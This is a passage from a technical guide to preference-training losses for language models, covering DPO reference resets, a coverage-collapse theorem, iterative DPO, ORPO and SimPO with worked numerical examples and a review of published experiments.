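For the example pair, with a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.5, each round adds 2 to the margin, taking it from −4 to −2, then 0, then +2. One round from the original reference with a beta of 0.167 also ends at +2. Any policy that can be reached by resetting the reference can therefore also be reached by lowering beta. Resets only weaken the pull towards the original checkpoint, and the pull disappears if they continue indefinitely.

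In practice, rounds stop well short of the optimum, but resetting the reference is still partly equivalent to lowering beta. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, raising a pair's margin from −40 to 0 at a beta of 0.1 takes 576 units of time. Resetting the reference after every 10 points of margin reduces this to 109, the same as a single run at a beta of 0.025, a quarter of the original.

Lowering beta and resetting the reference differ in how they treat pairs that have moved by different amounts. Suppose that at a beta of 0.1 the log-probability margin over the reference has grown by 40 for one pair and by only 2 for another, so their gradient weights are 0.02 and 0.45. Lowering beta to 0.025 without a reset changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.49, which still favours the pair the policy has learned less well. A reset makes both weights 0.5, so training goes back to pushing pairs the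 policy has already learned, along with any mislabelled pairs whose weights had fallen.

So any special benefit of resets must come from the training path or, when the answers change between rounds, from the new data. To test the effect of the path, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO at several betas and measured each model's KL divergence from the supervised checkpoint. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, the two methods scored about the same. At higher divergence, DPO's scores began to fall, while TR-DPO's stayed higher at the same divergence and reached a higher peak.

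DPO with a beta of 0.01 and TR-DPO with a beta of 0.03 ended about equally far from the checkpoint. The TR-DPO run used hard updates and reset the reference twice, so it had three rounds. Dividing 0.03 by 3 gives 0.01, as the formula predicts. The match may be partly luck, because the rounds were short and the last was less than half as long as the others. At these settings, TR-DPO left both the chosen and the rejected answers more probable than DPO did, which fits the idea that less probability had shifted to other text.

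This is the best evidence that resetting the reference has an effect that lowering beta doesn't. But it comes from one small, old model and a narrow set of prompts. The learning rate was also the same at every beta, although the best learning rate often changes with beta. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a recent model with both methods fully tuned.

### What the coverage-collapse theorem proves

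*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) shows one way that the course of training can matter even when the end point is the same. Its subject is policy-gradient training, where a model writes its own answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The paper defines coverage as one divided by the probability of writing a best answer, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. A model that writes a best answer one time in six on every prompt has a coverage of 6.

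Huang and colleagues' first theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. They construct a problem with one prompt and a base model whose coverage is at most 6. Expected reward rises at every step, yet the best answer's probability falls until it is exponentially small, because the policy can gain reward by shifting probability from bad answers to merely good ones. They call this coverage collapse. REINFORCE weights each answer by how often the policy samples it, so the training signal for the best answer almost vanishes. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward then takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help, because any penalty weak enough to allow nearly the best reward also allows the collapse.

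Resets avoid this by splitting the journey. Each round has a strong penalty, so the policy stays near its current reference and the problem is easy to solve. The second theorem covers $T$ rounds from a base model with coverage $C$. If every round ends close enough to its exact optimum, the final policy falls short of the best reward by at most

$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T}$$

and on most prompts every policy along the way writes a best answer at least half as often as the base model. The bound depends on $\beta/T$, the same ratio as in the equivalence above. Resets lead to the same place as a weak penalty, but by a route on which the learning signal survives.

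"Close enough" is strict here. For ten rounds and a coverage of 6, each round has to end within a KL divergence of about 0.000008 of its target. Huang and colleagues show that particular algorithms can meet this condition efficiently, but they mostly assume a model that adjusts only a linear layer on top of frozen features, with rewards that are linear in the same features.

The theorem doesn't cover DPO on fixed pairs, and its mechanism doesn't apply there. A pair stays in the dataset however improbable its answers become, and its gradient weight depends on the relative margin, not on how often the policy would generate either answer. Huang and colleagues say that online DPO, which draws new answers from the policy but keeps the original reference, is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum as the penalised reward. This is plausible, but they don't prove it, and a shared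 optimum isn't enough to show it because two methods can approach the same optimum along different paths. The theorem is more relevant when the policy generates its own training answers, because the best answer can't appear in a pair once the policy stops generating it.

### When the answers change too

Iterative DPO works in rounds. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The trained model becomes the next round's starting point and usually its reference. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features found inside other language models, runs two such rounds. Gains tend to shrink with each round. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which adds a supervised term to the DPO loss, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% after the first round and 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the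 next three.

Results like these can't show whether the new reference or the new answers caused the gains. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) comes closer to separating the two effects. It trains models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, and collects new answers every round whether or not the reference changes. Updating the reference gave better results on problems like those in training. The paper treats the choice as a way to set the strength of regularisation. A fixed reference keeps the policy near its starting point, which should help it retain other abilities, while an updated one lets training optimise for reward alone. The equivalence implies that lowering beta with a fixed reference should achieve some of the same gain.

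In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite combination, new answers without accumulated training. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a personality trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO. The latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, which also served as the reference, the optimism grew or held steady in most settings and sometimes became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model but still used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones, traits mostly didn't grow. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped after the second cycle.

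New answers alone therefore had little effect, and the amplification came from what the model carried over. But the starting weights and the reference changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The experiment also had no real judge and always counted the newest model's answers as better, which is close to a worst case for drift.

Resetting the reference doesn't guarantee progress on fixed pairs either. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains models that read images on easy, then medium, then hard pairs, resetting the reference between stages. Results improved steadily in that order, but when the order was reversed with the same resets, one measure of invented objects worsened from 10.0 after the first stage to 12.3 after the last. Data order also seemed to matter more than the updated reference in Kim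 and colleagues' sDPO.

### Errors that pass from one reference to the next

A reset makes the mistakes of one round the baseline for the next. Suppose a reversed label takes the example pair from −4 to −10, and the next round labels the pair correctly. With the original reference and a beta of 0.1, the pair has a weight of 0.65, because the policy now favours the correct response less than the reference does. After a reset the weight is the usual 0.50, so the pair loses the extra weight that would have helped to undo the mistake.

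Fu and Xue varied the share of reversed labels in their three-round experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues with a beta of 0.1, and a reward model labelled new answers after each round. The win rates below are against the supervised model. In the last column, the reference was a merged model.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
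|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO was still improving in the third round, so resetting the reference over three rounds does no harm in itself. With 10% of labels reversed, the win rate fell in the last round. It fell more on UltraFeedback prompts, which the model had not trained on, than on the dialogues, dropping from 57.4 to 51.1 on UltraFeedback.

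TPMM-DPO builds each new reference by averaging the weights of all the models so far. It learns each model's share of the average by minimising a preference loss on the pairs, with a bonus that stops one model from making up the whole average. At 10% noise, the learned average scored 68.4 in the third round, compared with 63.7 for a plain average. The merged model includes earlier checkpoints, so it partly resets the reference and keeps some of the pull towards the starting checkpoint.

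Fu and Xue attribute the improvement to less accumulated noise, but their results suggest another cause. The merged reference was ahead by 6.9 points with clean labels and 8.7 points with 10% of them reversed, so most of the advantage appears without added noise. Fu and Xue also didn't test new pairs with the original reference. That run would show whether the errors persist through the reference or just through the policy's weights, which carry over either way.

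### When to update, and what to log

A lower $\beta$ with a fixed reference is worth trying before resets, because it needs no extra code and the reference log-probabilities can be stored. If resets still seem worthwhile, a run with $k$ rounds needs to be compared with a single run of the same total length at $\beta/k$. Resets are justified only if they outperform that single run.

The average gradient weight shows whether a reset would do much. At a beta of 0.01 and an average relative margin of 20, the weight is typically still 0.45, so a reset raises it only slightly, to 0.5. At a beta of 0.1, the same margin gives a weight of 0.12, which a reset roughly quadruples. Resetting once or twice while the learning rate is still substantial is a safer starting point than resetting at a fixed interval copied from another model.

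The timing of reference updates can also depend on results. *ATLAS* (2026) trains in phases and uses the difference in task scores between the new policy and the current reference to manage updates conservatively. A simple version is to replace the reference with the policy only when the policy beats it on held-out prompts. This prevents the policy from a bad round from becoming the new reference, provided the judge isn't the one that labelled the preference pairs.

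After a hard reset, the loss on the next batch should be 0.693 again and both logged rewards should be 0. These values confirm that the copy worked, but the trainer's usual metrics now measure only changes since the reset. The developer should therefore log the KL divergence from the original checkpoint as well as from the current reference. If the example's two answers are the only ones possible and the margin moves from −4 to +2 in three equal rounds, the divergences from the current reference are 0.13, 0.43 and 0.33, but the divergence from the original checkpoint ends at 3.18.

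Estimating both divergences takes a few hundred fixed prompts, and the original checkpoint can sit on disk between measurements.

Text can deteriorate before a judge's scores show it. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, the coherence score fell only a little, but by the fourth cycle the sentences had become very short and the style repetitive. The variety of the model's output was also an unreliable warning, because it rose at first and dropped only in the runs that broke down badly. Gorbatovski and colleagues also saw repeated words at their lowest beta with soft updates. Sentence length, repeated phrases and the win rate on unfamiliar prompts are worth tracking in every round. It is also worth keeping each round's checkpoint and picking the best on a validation set, as *Building Math Agents* does, because the last round is often not the best.

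## Training without a reference: ORPO and SimPO

Each reset of the reference weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to its original checkpoint. ORPO and SimPO, two losses from 2024, use no reference model. Both still depend heavily on the starting weights, and both need some other way to stop the policy from drifting into bad text.

Simply deleting the reference margin from the DPO loss works badly, because the reference also cancels much of the effect of length. The example pair's margin of −4 comes from the chosen answer's extra tokens, and without the reference, training would have to make long answers unnaturally probable to reverse it. ORPO and SimPO therefore use the average log-probability per token:

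$$\bar\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. By this measure, the chosen answer in the example scores −1.20 and the rejected one −1.45, so the pair is already in the right order, even though it is pessimistic under DPO.

### ORPO: supervised training with a penalty

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers tends to make the rejected ones more probable too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, saw this when they trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers of Anthropic's dialogues. The log-probabilities of both kinds of answer rose together. Their remedy, odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a penalty to the supervised loss, so that a single stage of training teaches a pretrained model both to answer and to prefer the better answer:

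$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \underbrace{-\,\bar\ell(y_w)}_{\text{supervised loss}}\; \underbrace{-\,\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)}_{\text{penalty}}, \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = e^{\bar\ell(y)}$$

The setting $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty, and $p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. In the example, $p$ is 0.301 for the chosen answer and 0.235 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.431 and 0.307, their ratio is 1.41, and the penalty before weighting is 0.537. With a lambda of 0.1, the loss is

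$$1.20 + 0.1 \times 0.537 = 1.254$$

so the supervised term makes up about 96% of it.

The gradient is just as lopsided. Writing $\delta$ for $1/(1 + \text{odds ratio})$, it is

$$-\nabla \bar\ell(y_w) \;-\; \lambda\,\delta \left[\frac{\nabla \bar\ell(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \frac{\nabla \bar\ell(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right]$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.42. The push towards the chosen answer has a weight of 1.06, of which 1 comes from the supervised term, and the push away from the rejected answer has a weight of 0.054. At this lambda, ORPO is supervised fine-tuning with a small penalty on the rejected answers. The penalty shrinks as the odds ratio grows, but the supervised term keeps its full weight.

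The paper's derivation omits the minus sign from the penalty's gradient. A training step that followed the printed formula would favour the rejected answer. Training software computes the gradient from the loss itself, so the error shouldn't have affected the experiments. Hong and colleagues also wrongly state that the factor $1/(1-p)$ amplifies the gradient when an answer's probability $p$ is low. The factor is close to 1 for improbable answers and grows as $p$ rises.

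ORPO uses odds instead of plain probabilities to keep the penalty mild. Suppose the chosen answer's typical token probability has reached 0.8, and the log-ratio needs to be 2 before the penalty mostly fades. The rejected answer's typical token probability then has to fall to 0.35 with odds, but to 0.11 with plain probabilities, which suppresses text that is often fluent much more. In the ORPO paper's test on UltraFeedback, the plain ratio quickly pushed the rejected answers' average log-probability below −4, while the odds ratio did so only once the model had begun to overfit.

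### SimPO: a fixed margin per token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keep the two-stage recipe. Their method starts from a supervised checkpoint, as DPO does, and has no supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\bar\ell(y_w) - \bar\ell(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)$$

The target margin $\gamma$ (gamma) is the amount by which the scaled score of the chosen answer should exceed that of the rejected one. With a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1, the example pair gives

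$$-\log \sigma(2 \times 0.25 - 1) = -\log \sigma(-0.5) = 0.974$$

The pair is in the right order, but its lead of 0.25 per token is only half the target, which is $\gamma/\beta$ or 0.5.

SimPO's beta is on a different scale from DPO's because it multiplies the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token response, a SimPO beta of 2 gives the total log-probability the same weight as a DPO beta of 0.02. For a 400-token response, the equivalent DPO beta is 0.005. SimPO's beta also doesn't control how close the trained model stays to a reference model, since the loss doesn't include one.

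The gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\Big(\gamma - \beta\,\big[\bar\ell(y_w) - \bar\ell(y_l)\big]\Big)\,\big[\nabla \bar\ell(y_w) - \nabla \bar\ell(y_l)\big]$$

SimPO differs from DPO in how it weights answers and pairs. DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so the 100-token answer counts for more than the 80-token one, whereas SimPO averages over tokens, so the two answers count equally. SimPO also weights each pair by how the policy ranks it, while DPO uses how far the policy has improved on the reference. The example pair starts with a weight of 0.62, a pair whose chosen answer trails by 0.25 per token starts at 0.82, and one whose chosen answer leads by 1 per token starts at 0.27. SimPO therefore avoids premature satisfaction on misranked pairs, but its first steps depend on how the starting checkpoint ranks the pairs, unlike those of a standard DPO run.

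### Losses that can't be compared

At the first step, the example pair has a loss of 0.693 under DPO, 0.974 under SimPO and 1.254 under ORPO. These losses don't show which method starts ahead, because DPO's is the same for every checkpoint, SimPO's includes a target that the developer picked, and most of ORPO's measures how predictable the chosen text is.

Even changes in the loss don't compare. Suppose that training moves the chosen answer from −1.20 to −1.10 per token and the rejected one from −1.45 to −1.60. The model is the same in every row of this table:

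| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| SimPO, beta 2, gamma 1 | 0.974 | 0.693 |
| SimPO, beta 10, gamma 3 | 0.974 | 0.127 |
| ORPO, lambda 0.1 | 1.254 | 1.141 |

The two SimPO settings begin at the same loss, but the second has a gradient five times as large. Ranking the methods requires testing the models' answers.

The start-up check also changes, because a SimPO or ORPO run doesn't start at a fixed loss like DPO's 0.693. The developer has to compute the expected initial loss from the starting checkpoint's log-probabilities on the first batch.

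### What replaces the reference's steadying effect

In DPO's closed-form solution, the reference keeps implausible text improbable unless its reward is high. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the matching formula for a loss without a reference. If the objective rewards entropy (the variety of the policy's output) instead of penalising distance from a reference, the best policy is

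$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the price put on entropy. The same substitution that produces the DPO loss then produces SimPO's, apart from the length normalisation and the target margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions that the derivation doesn't supply.

The supervised checkpoint does not appear in this formula. If a garbled answer and a fluent one had the same reward, the optimal policy would produce them equally often. A SimPO model stays fluent because it starts out fluent and a short training run changes it little. Dropping the reference therefore makes the initialisation more important, since the checkpoint's knowledge now enters only through the starting weights.

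*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that nobody can train SimPO to convergence without overfitting. The conclusion is fair, though DPO has a similar problem when each pair has a single label.

Sources disagree about what keeps SimPO stable. In its comparison of preference losses, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the target margin, gamma, as SimPO's form of regularisation. Cho interprets SimPO as DPO with one constant in place of each pair's reference margin, which makes gamma a rough substitute for the reference. But gamma does a poor job of restraining the policy. Raising it from 0 to 1.6 in the example raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.38 to 0.75, and Meng and colleagues found that higher values made the chosen answers less probable on average. They attribute SimPO's stability not to gamma but to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects,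 and the general ability of large models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Under these conditions, the trained policy's KL divergence from the supervised checkpoint stayed fairly small without any penalty.

Çağatan and Akgün's experiments with freshly sampled answers suggest that a fixed dataset also helps when there is no reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with either the usual KL penalty or an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all the entropy runs over-optimised, meaning that they raised the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. The 2.8B model did so even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its supervised checkpoint. With the KL penalty, training at 10⁻⁶ was stable. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus gives a larger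 reward for answers that have become improbable, so it does not limit the drift. Each setting had one seed, and the models are old, but the contrast was consistent. A developer who plans to generate new answers during training has more reason to keep a reference than one with a fixed set of pairs.

Çağatan and Akgün also suggest that, on fixed pairs, the reference may do little more than supply a bounded margin, because the average reference margin stayed within a narrow range during a DPO run. But batch averages don't show how much the margin varies between pairs, and a constant margin can't reproduce that variation.

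ORPO's anchor is easier to identify, because its supervised term directly opposes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. If the chosen answer's log-probability in the example falls to −2.00 per token and the rejected answer's to −3.00, SimPO's loss falls from 0.974 to 0.313, but ORPO's rises from 1.254 to 2.029.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) has a similar anchor. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed it for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, to train a model to avoid translations that are good but slightly flawed. Their loss is DPO's with the reference margin set to zero, plus a supervised term on the chosen answer. They prove that the preference part is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal policy that already matches the preferred data. The proof therefore has little bearing on replacing an ordinary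 supervised checkpoint. CPO also uses total log-probabilities, so it has no correction for length. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues' CPO model trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote answers 48% longer than their SimPO model's.

### The original ORPO experiments

Hong and colleagues first compared methods on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. On Anthropic's dialogues, ORPO's win rate against DPO rose with model size, from 41.7% to 49.4% and then 70.9%. On UltraFeedback, it rose from 48.8% to 57.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the training schedules differed and DPO used a single beta of 0.1. The DPO models trained for up to three epochs after one supervised epoch, while ORPO could train for up to ten.

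They then trained larger pretrained models on UltraFeedback alone. These AlpacaEval 2 scores are plain win rates without the correction for length:

| Model | Lambda | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), supervised then DPO | – | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), ORPO | 0.25 | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 0.2 | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B), supervised then DPO | – | 90.6 | 11.0 |
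| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 0.1 | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 0.1 | 91.4 | 12.2 |

ORPO's most impressive result at the time was on Mistral, where one epoch on about 61,000 pairs matched Zephyr's longer two-stage recipe. The differences between their AlpacaEval 2 scores are within the noise, since each score has a standard error of about 1 point. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Hong and colleagues' own DPO run on Llama 2 produced text they couldn't evaluate, which suggests a faulty baseline more than a strength of ORPO.

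In a test on Mistral, changing lambda, which sets the balance between the two terms, affected both the probabilities of the answers and the model's benchmark results. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones stayed nearly as probable. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them widened, as also happens with DPO. On MT-Bench, the model trained at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better on role-play and the humanities.

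### The original SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues tested four starting points. Two were supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which they trained on UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs, following the Zephyr recipe. The other two were the companies' own Instruct versions. Each Instruct model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model selected the best and the worst as the preference pair. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the Arena-Hard score.

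| Starting point | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2 it led by 3.8 to 6.4 points, always more than two standard errors. On Arena-Hard it led by 6.2 and 7.5 points when training started from the supervised checkpoints, but by only 4.7 and 1.2 points when it started from the Instruct models.

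The starting checkpoint mattered more than the loss. DPO from Llama 3 Instruct scored 40.3, almost twice what SimPO scored from the supervised Llama. The preference pairs also differed, so the starting weights don't account for the whole gap, but no change of loss in the table makes nearly as large a difference.

The search also covered 48 possible settings for SimPO but only 12 for DPO. Both could use four learning rates, but SimPO combined them with two betas and six gammas, while DPO had only three betas. Yuan and colleagues report 24.3 for plain DPO on the supervised Llama recipe, which is above SimPO's 22.0 here, so it is unclear how much of SimPO's lead would remain after careful tuning.

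Meng and colleagues say that they started ORPO from the same checkpoints as the other methods, and that it did better from a supervised checkpoint than from a pretrained model. But the ORPO score they list for the supervised Mistral comes from a model that Hong and colleagues trained directly from the pretrained weights and released. ORPO gained little from Llama 3 Instruct because its supervised term mostly teaches the model to imitate its own best answers, and a good model has little to learn from that.

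Better preference labels narrowed the gaps. When a stronger reward model ranked the Llama 3 Instruct answers, length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 48.2 for DPO and 53.7 for SimPO. Without the length correction, both had a win rate of 47.5, so SimPO's advantage on that benchmark came from writing shorter answers that won about as often. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 35.2 and SimPO 36.5.

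The best-known SimPO model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1 to 72.4, while DPO raised it to 67.8. On Arena-Hard the two methods were level, with 59.1 for SimPO and 58.9 for DPO. SimPO also moved the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena in September 2024. That is better evidence than the judge's scores because real users cast the votes, but the DPO version wasn't on the leaderboard for comparison.

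### Which part of SimPO does the work

Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn, and also added each part to DPO. The scores are length-controlled win rates:

| Version | Mistral 7B, supervised | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO, gamma set to 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO, totals instead of averages | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
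| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation is the essential part of SimPO. Without it, the models fell behind DPO and produced long, repetitive passages. When training started from the supervised Mistral checkpoint, removing normalisation increased average answer length by about a quarter. The same bias towards length appears in the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, which was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation. DPO's reference model therefore removes some of the length effect but not all of it.

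The supervised Mistral results also suggest that SimPO's advantage didn't come from leaving out the reference. DPO with length normalisation kept the reference and scored 21.0, within noise of SimPO's 21.5. Developers can try this in Hugging Face's DPO trainer, which offers a length-normalised loss called `sigmoid_norm`. When training started from Mistral Instruct, however, length normalisation lowered DPO's score by 5 points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the existing UltraFeedback pairs have a strong length bias and the regenerated ones don't. This explains why normalisation had less to correct with Mistral Instruct, but not why it lowered the score.

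Gamma matters less, and its best value varies a lot. The four settings used values from 0.3 to 1.6, which correspond to target leads of 0.12 to 0.8 per token. As gamma increased, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell.

This pattern weakens Meng and colleagues' main argument for averages. They point out that DPO's reward doesn't match the average log-probability that roughly guides generation. Among the training pairs that a DPO model's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen answer with the lower average log-probability. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average as its reward. But sampling an answer token by token doesn't involve comparing the averages of two finished answers. If a closer match were all that mattered, the text should have kept improving as the ranking improved.

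### Memory and computation

Xu and colleagues say DPO needs twice the memory and time of supervised training because it runs two models. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per pair for DPO and two for ORPO. Both descriptions make the saving from dropping the reference model sound larger than it is, because a training step also includes a backward pass, which the reference model never needs.

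By the earlier rule of thumb (6 units of computation for training, 2 for scoring), dropping a reference model as large as the policy cuts total computation by a quarter. The reduction is a fifth if the trainer repeats the policy's forward pass to save memory, as many do. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time for SimPO than for an ordinary DPO implementation on Llama 3 8B with eight H100 processors.

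They also measured about 10% less memory use per processor. Full fine-tuning typically takes around 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen 16-bit reference adds 2. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that removing the reference saves 70 to 140 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, the policy itself needs over 1,000 GB. The saving can be a much larger share of the total when the optimiser uses little memory, as in Lambert's estimate of about half.

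Computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance gives DPO nearly all of these savings. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could then use as little memory as SimPO. In Hugging Face's trainer, the setting is `precompute_ref_log_probs`, and this computation can use a larger batch size than training. The setting doesn't work with streamed datasets or with the memory-saving Liger kernels. For 64,000 pairs, the stored values take up about half a megabyte.

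A tuning search of nine full runs takes 72 units of computation if the reference model is loaded each time, 56 with stored reference values, and 54 with SimPO. Trying a second value of gamma would add far more computation to the SimPO search than the 2 units it saves over using stored values.

ORPO can save much more because it also removes the supervised stage, which in the Zephyr recipe covers about 200,000 dialogues, more text than the preference stage. This saving applies only to developers starting from a pretrained model, since those with a good supervised checkpoint have already completed that stage.

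### How training goes wrong

The most common failure of SimPO is forgetting. After users reported that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct at lower learning rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
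| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. Tuning on AlpacaEval 2 alone would therefore have favoured the model that was much worse at mathematics. Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off over a similar range, and it is not known why. At learning rates around 10⁻⁵, SimPO can make a model incoherent or endlessly repetitive.

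Models can also lose abilities when trained with DPO. In Meng and colleagues' main experiments, the supervised Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 46.3 to 38.7 after DPO and to 31.5 after SimPO, but rose to 50.0 after ORPO. Starting from Llama 3 Instruct, the score fell from 68.7 to about 50 with both DPO and SimPO, and to 64.6 with ORPO. ORPO's supervised term seems to help preserve mathematical ability, though ORPO lowered the score more than DPO did when starting from Mistral Instruct.

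In the Llama 3 Instruct runs with better labels, adding a supervised term to SimPO raised GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7 to 41.4. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that SimPO alone sometimes made the model stray from the instructions in its prompt, and adds a supervised term to prevent this. For a task that needs a fixed output format, some loss in chat win rate matters little.

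*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) addresses the fall in both answers' probabilities more directly. Afanasyev and Iov argue that heavy pressure on rejected answers destroys valid grammar and formatting, because most of a rejected answer is usually fine. Their loss has a supervised term for the chosen answer, a penalty that stops individual tokens of the rejected answer from becoming too improbable, and a preference term that switches off once the margin is wide enough. They report better results than DPO and SimPO when training starts from supervised versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The diagnosis is sound, but the comparison is weak. They trained LoRA adapters with every method at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a twentieth of what Hugging Face suggests for adapters, and used one fixed setting each for DPO and SimPO. Under those conditions, a loss with a strong supervised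 term could do better just by learning faster.

Answers can also become too long, even when log-probabilities are averaged over tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's when training started from the supervised Mistral, but slightly shorter when it started from Llama 3 Instruct. ORPO has a different side effect, which is that it makes answers less varied. When Hong and colleagues sampled several answers to the same prompt, the average similarity between them was 0.89 for Phi-2 trained with ORPO and 0.80 for Phi-2 trained with DPO. This matters if the model will later write its own preference pairs.

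The loss can keep falling despite any of these problems. For SimPO, the most useful extra metric to log is the average log-probability of the chosen answers on its own, since a steady decline in it is the first sign of drift. Choosing the learning rate requires a mathematics or knowledge test as well as the chat benchmark. Gamma is easiest to tune as a fraction of beta, because that fraction is the target lead per token whatever the value of beta. A reasonable range for the fraction is 0.25 to 0.4.

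## Deciding between tuned DPO and a reference-free loss

In their respective papers, SimPO beat DPO from every starting point tested, and ORPO matched a longer DPO recipe with a single training stage. Both results compare whole recipes that differ in the reference, the length correction, the supervised stage and the amount of tuning. A developer deciding whether to drop the reference needs experiments that separate these changes.

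### Removing the reference and nothing else

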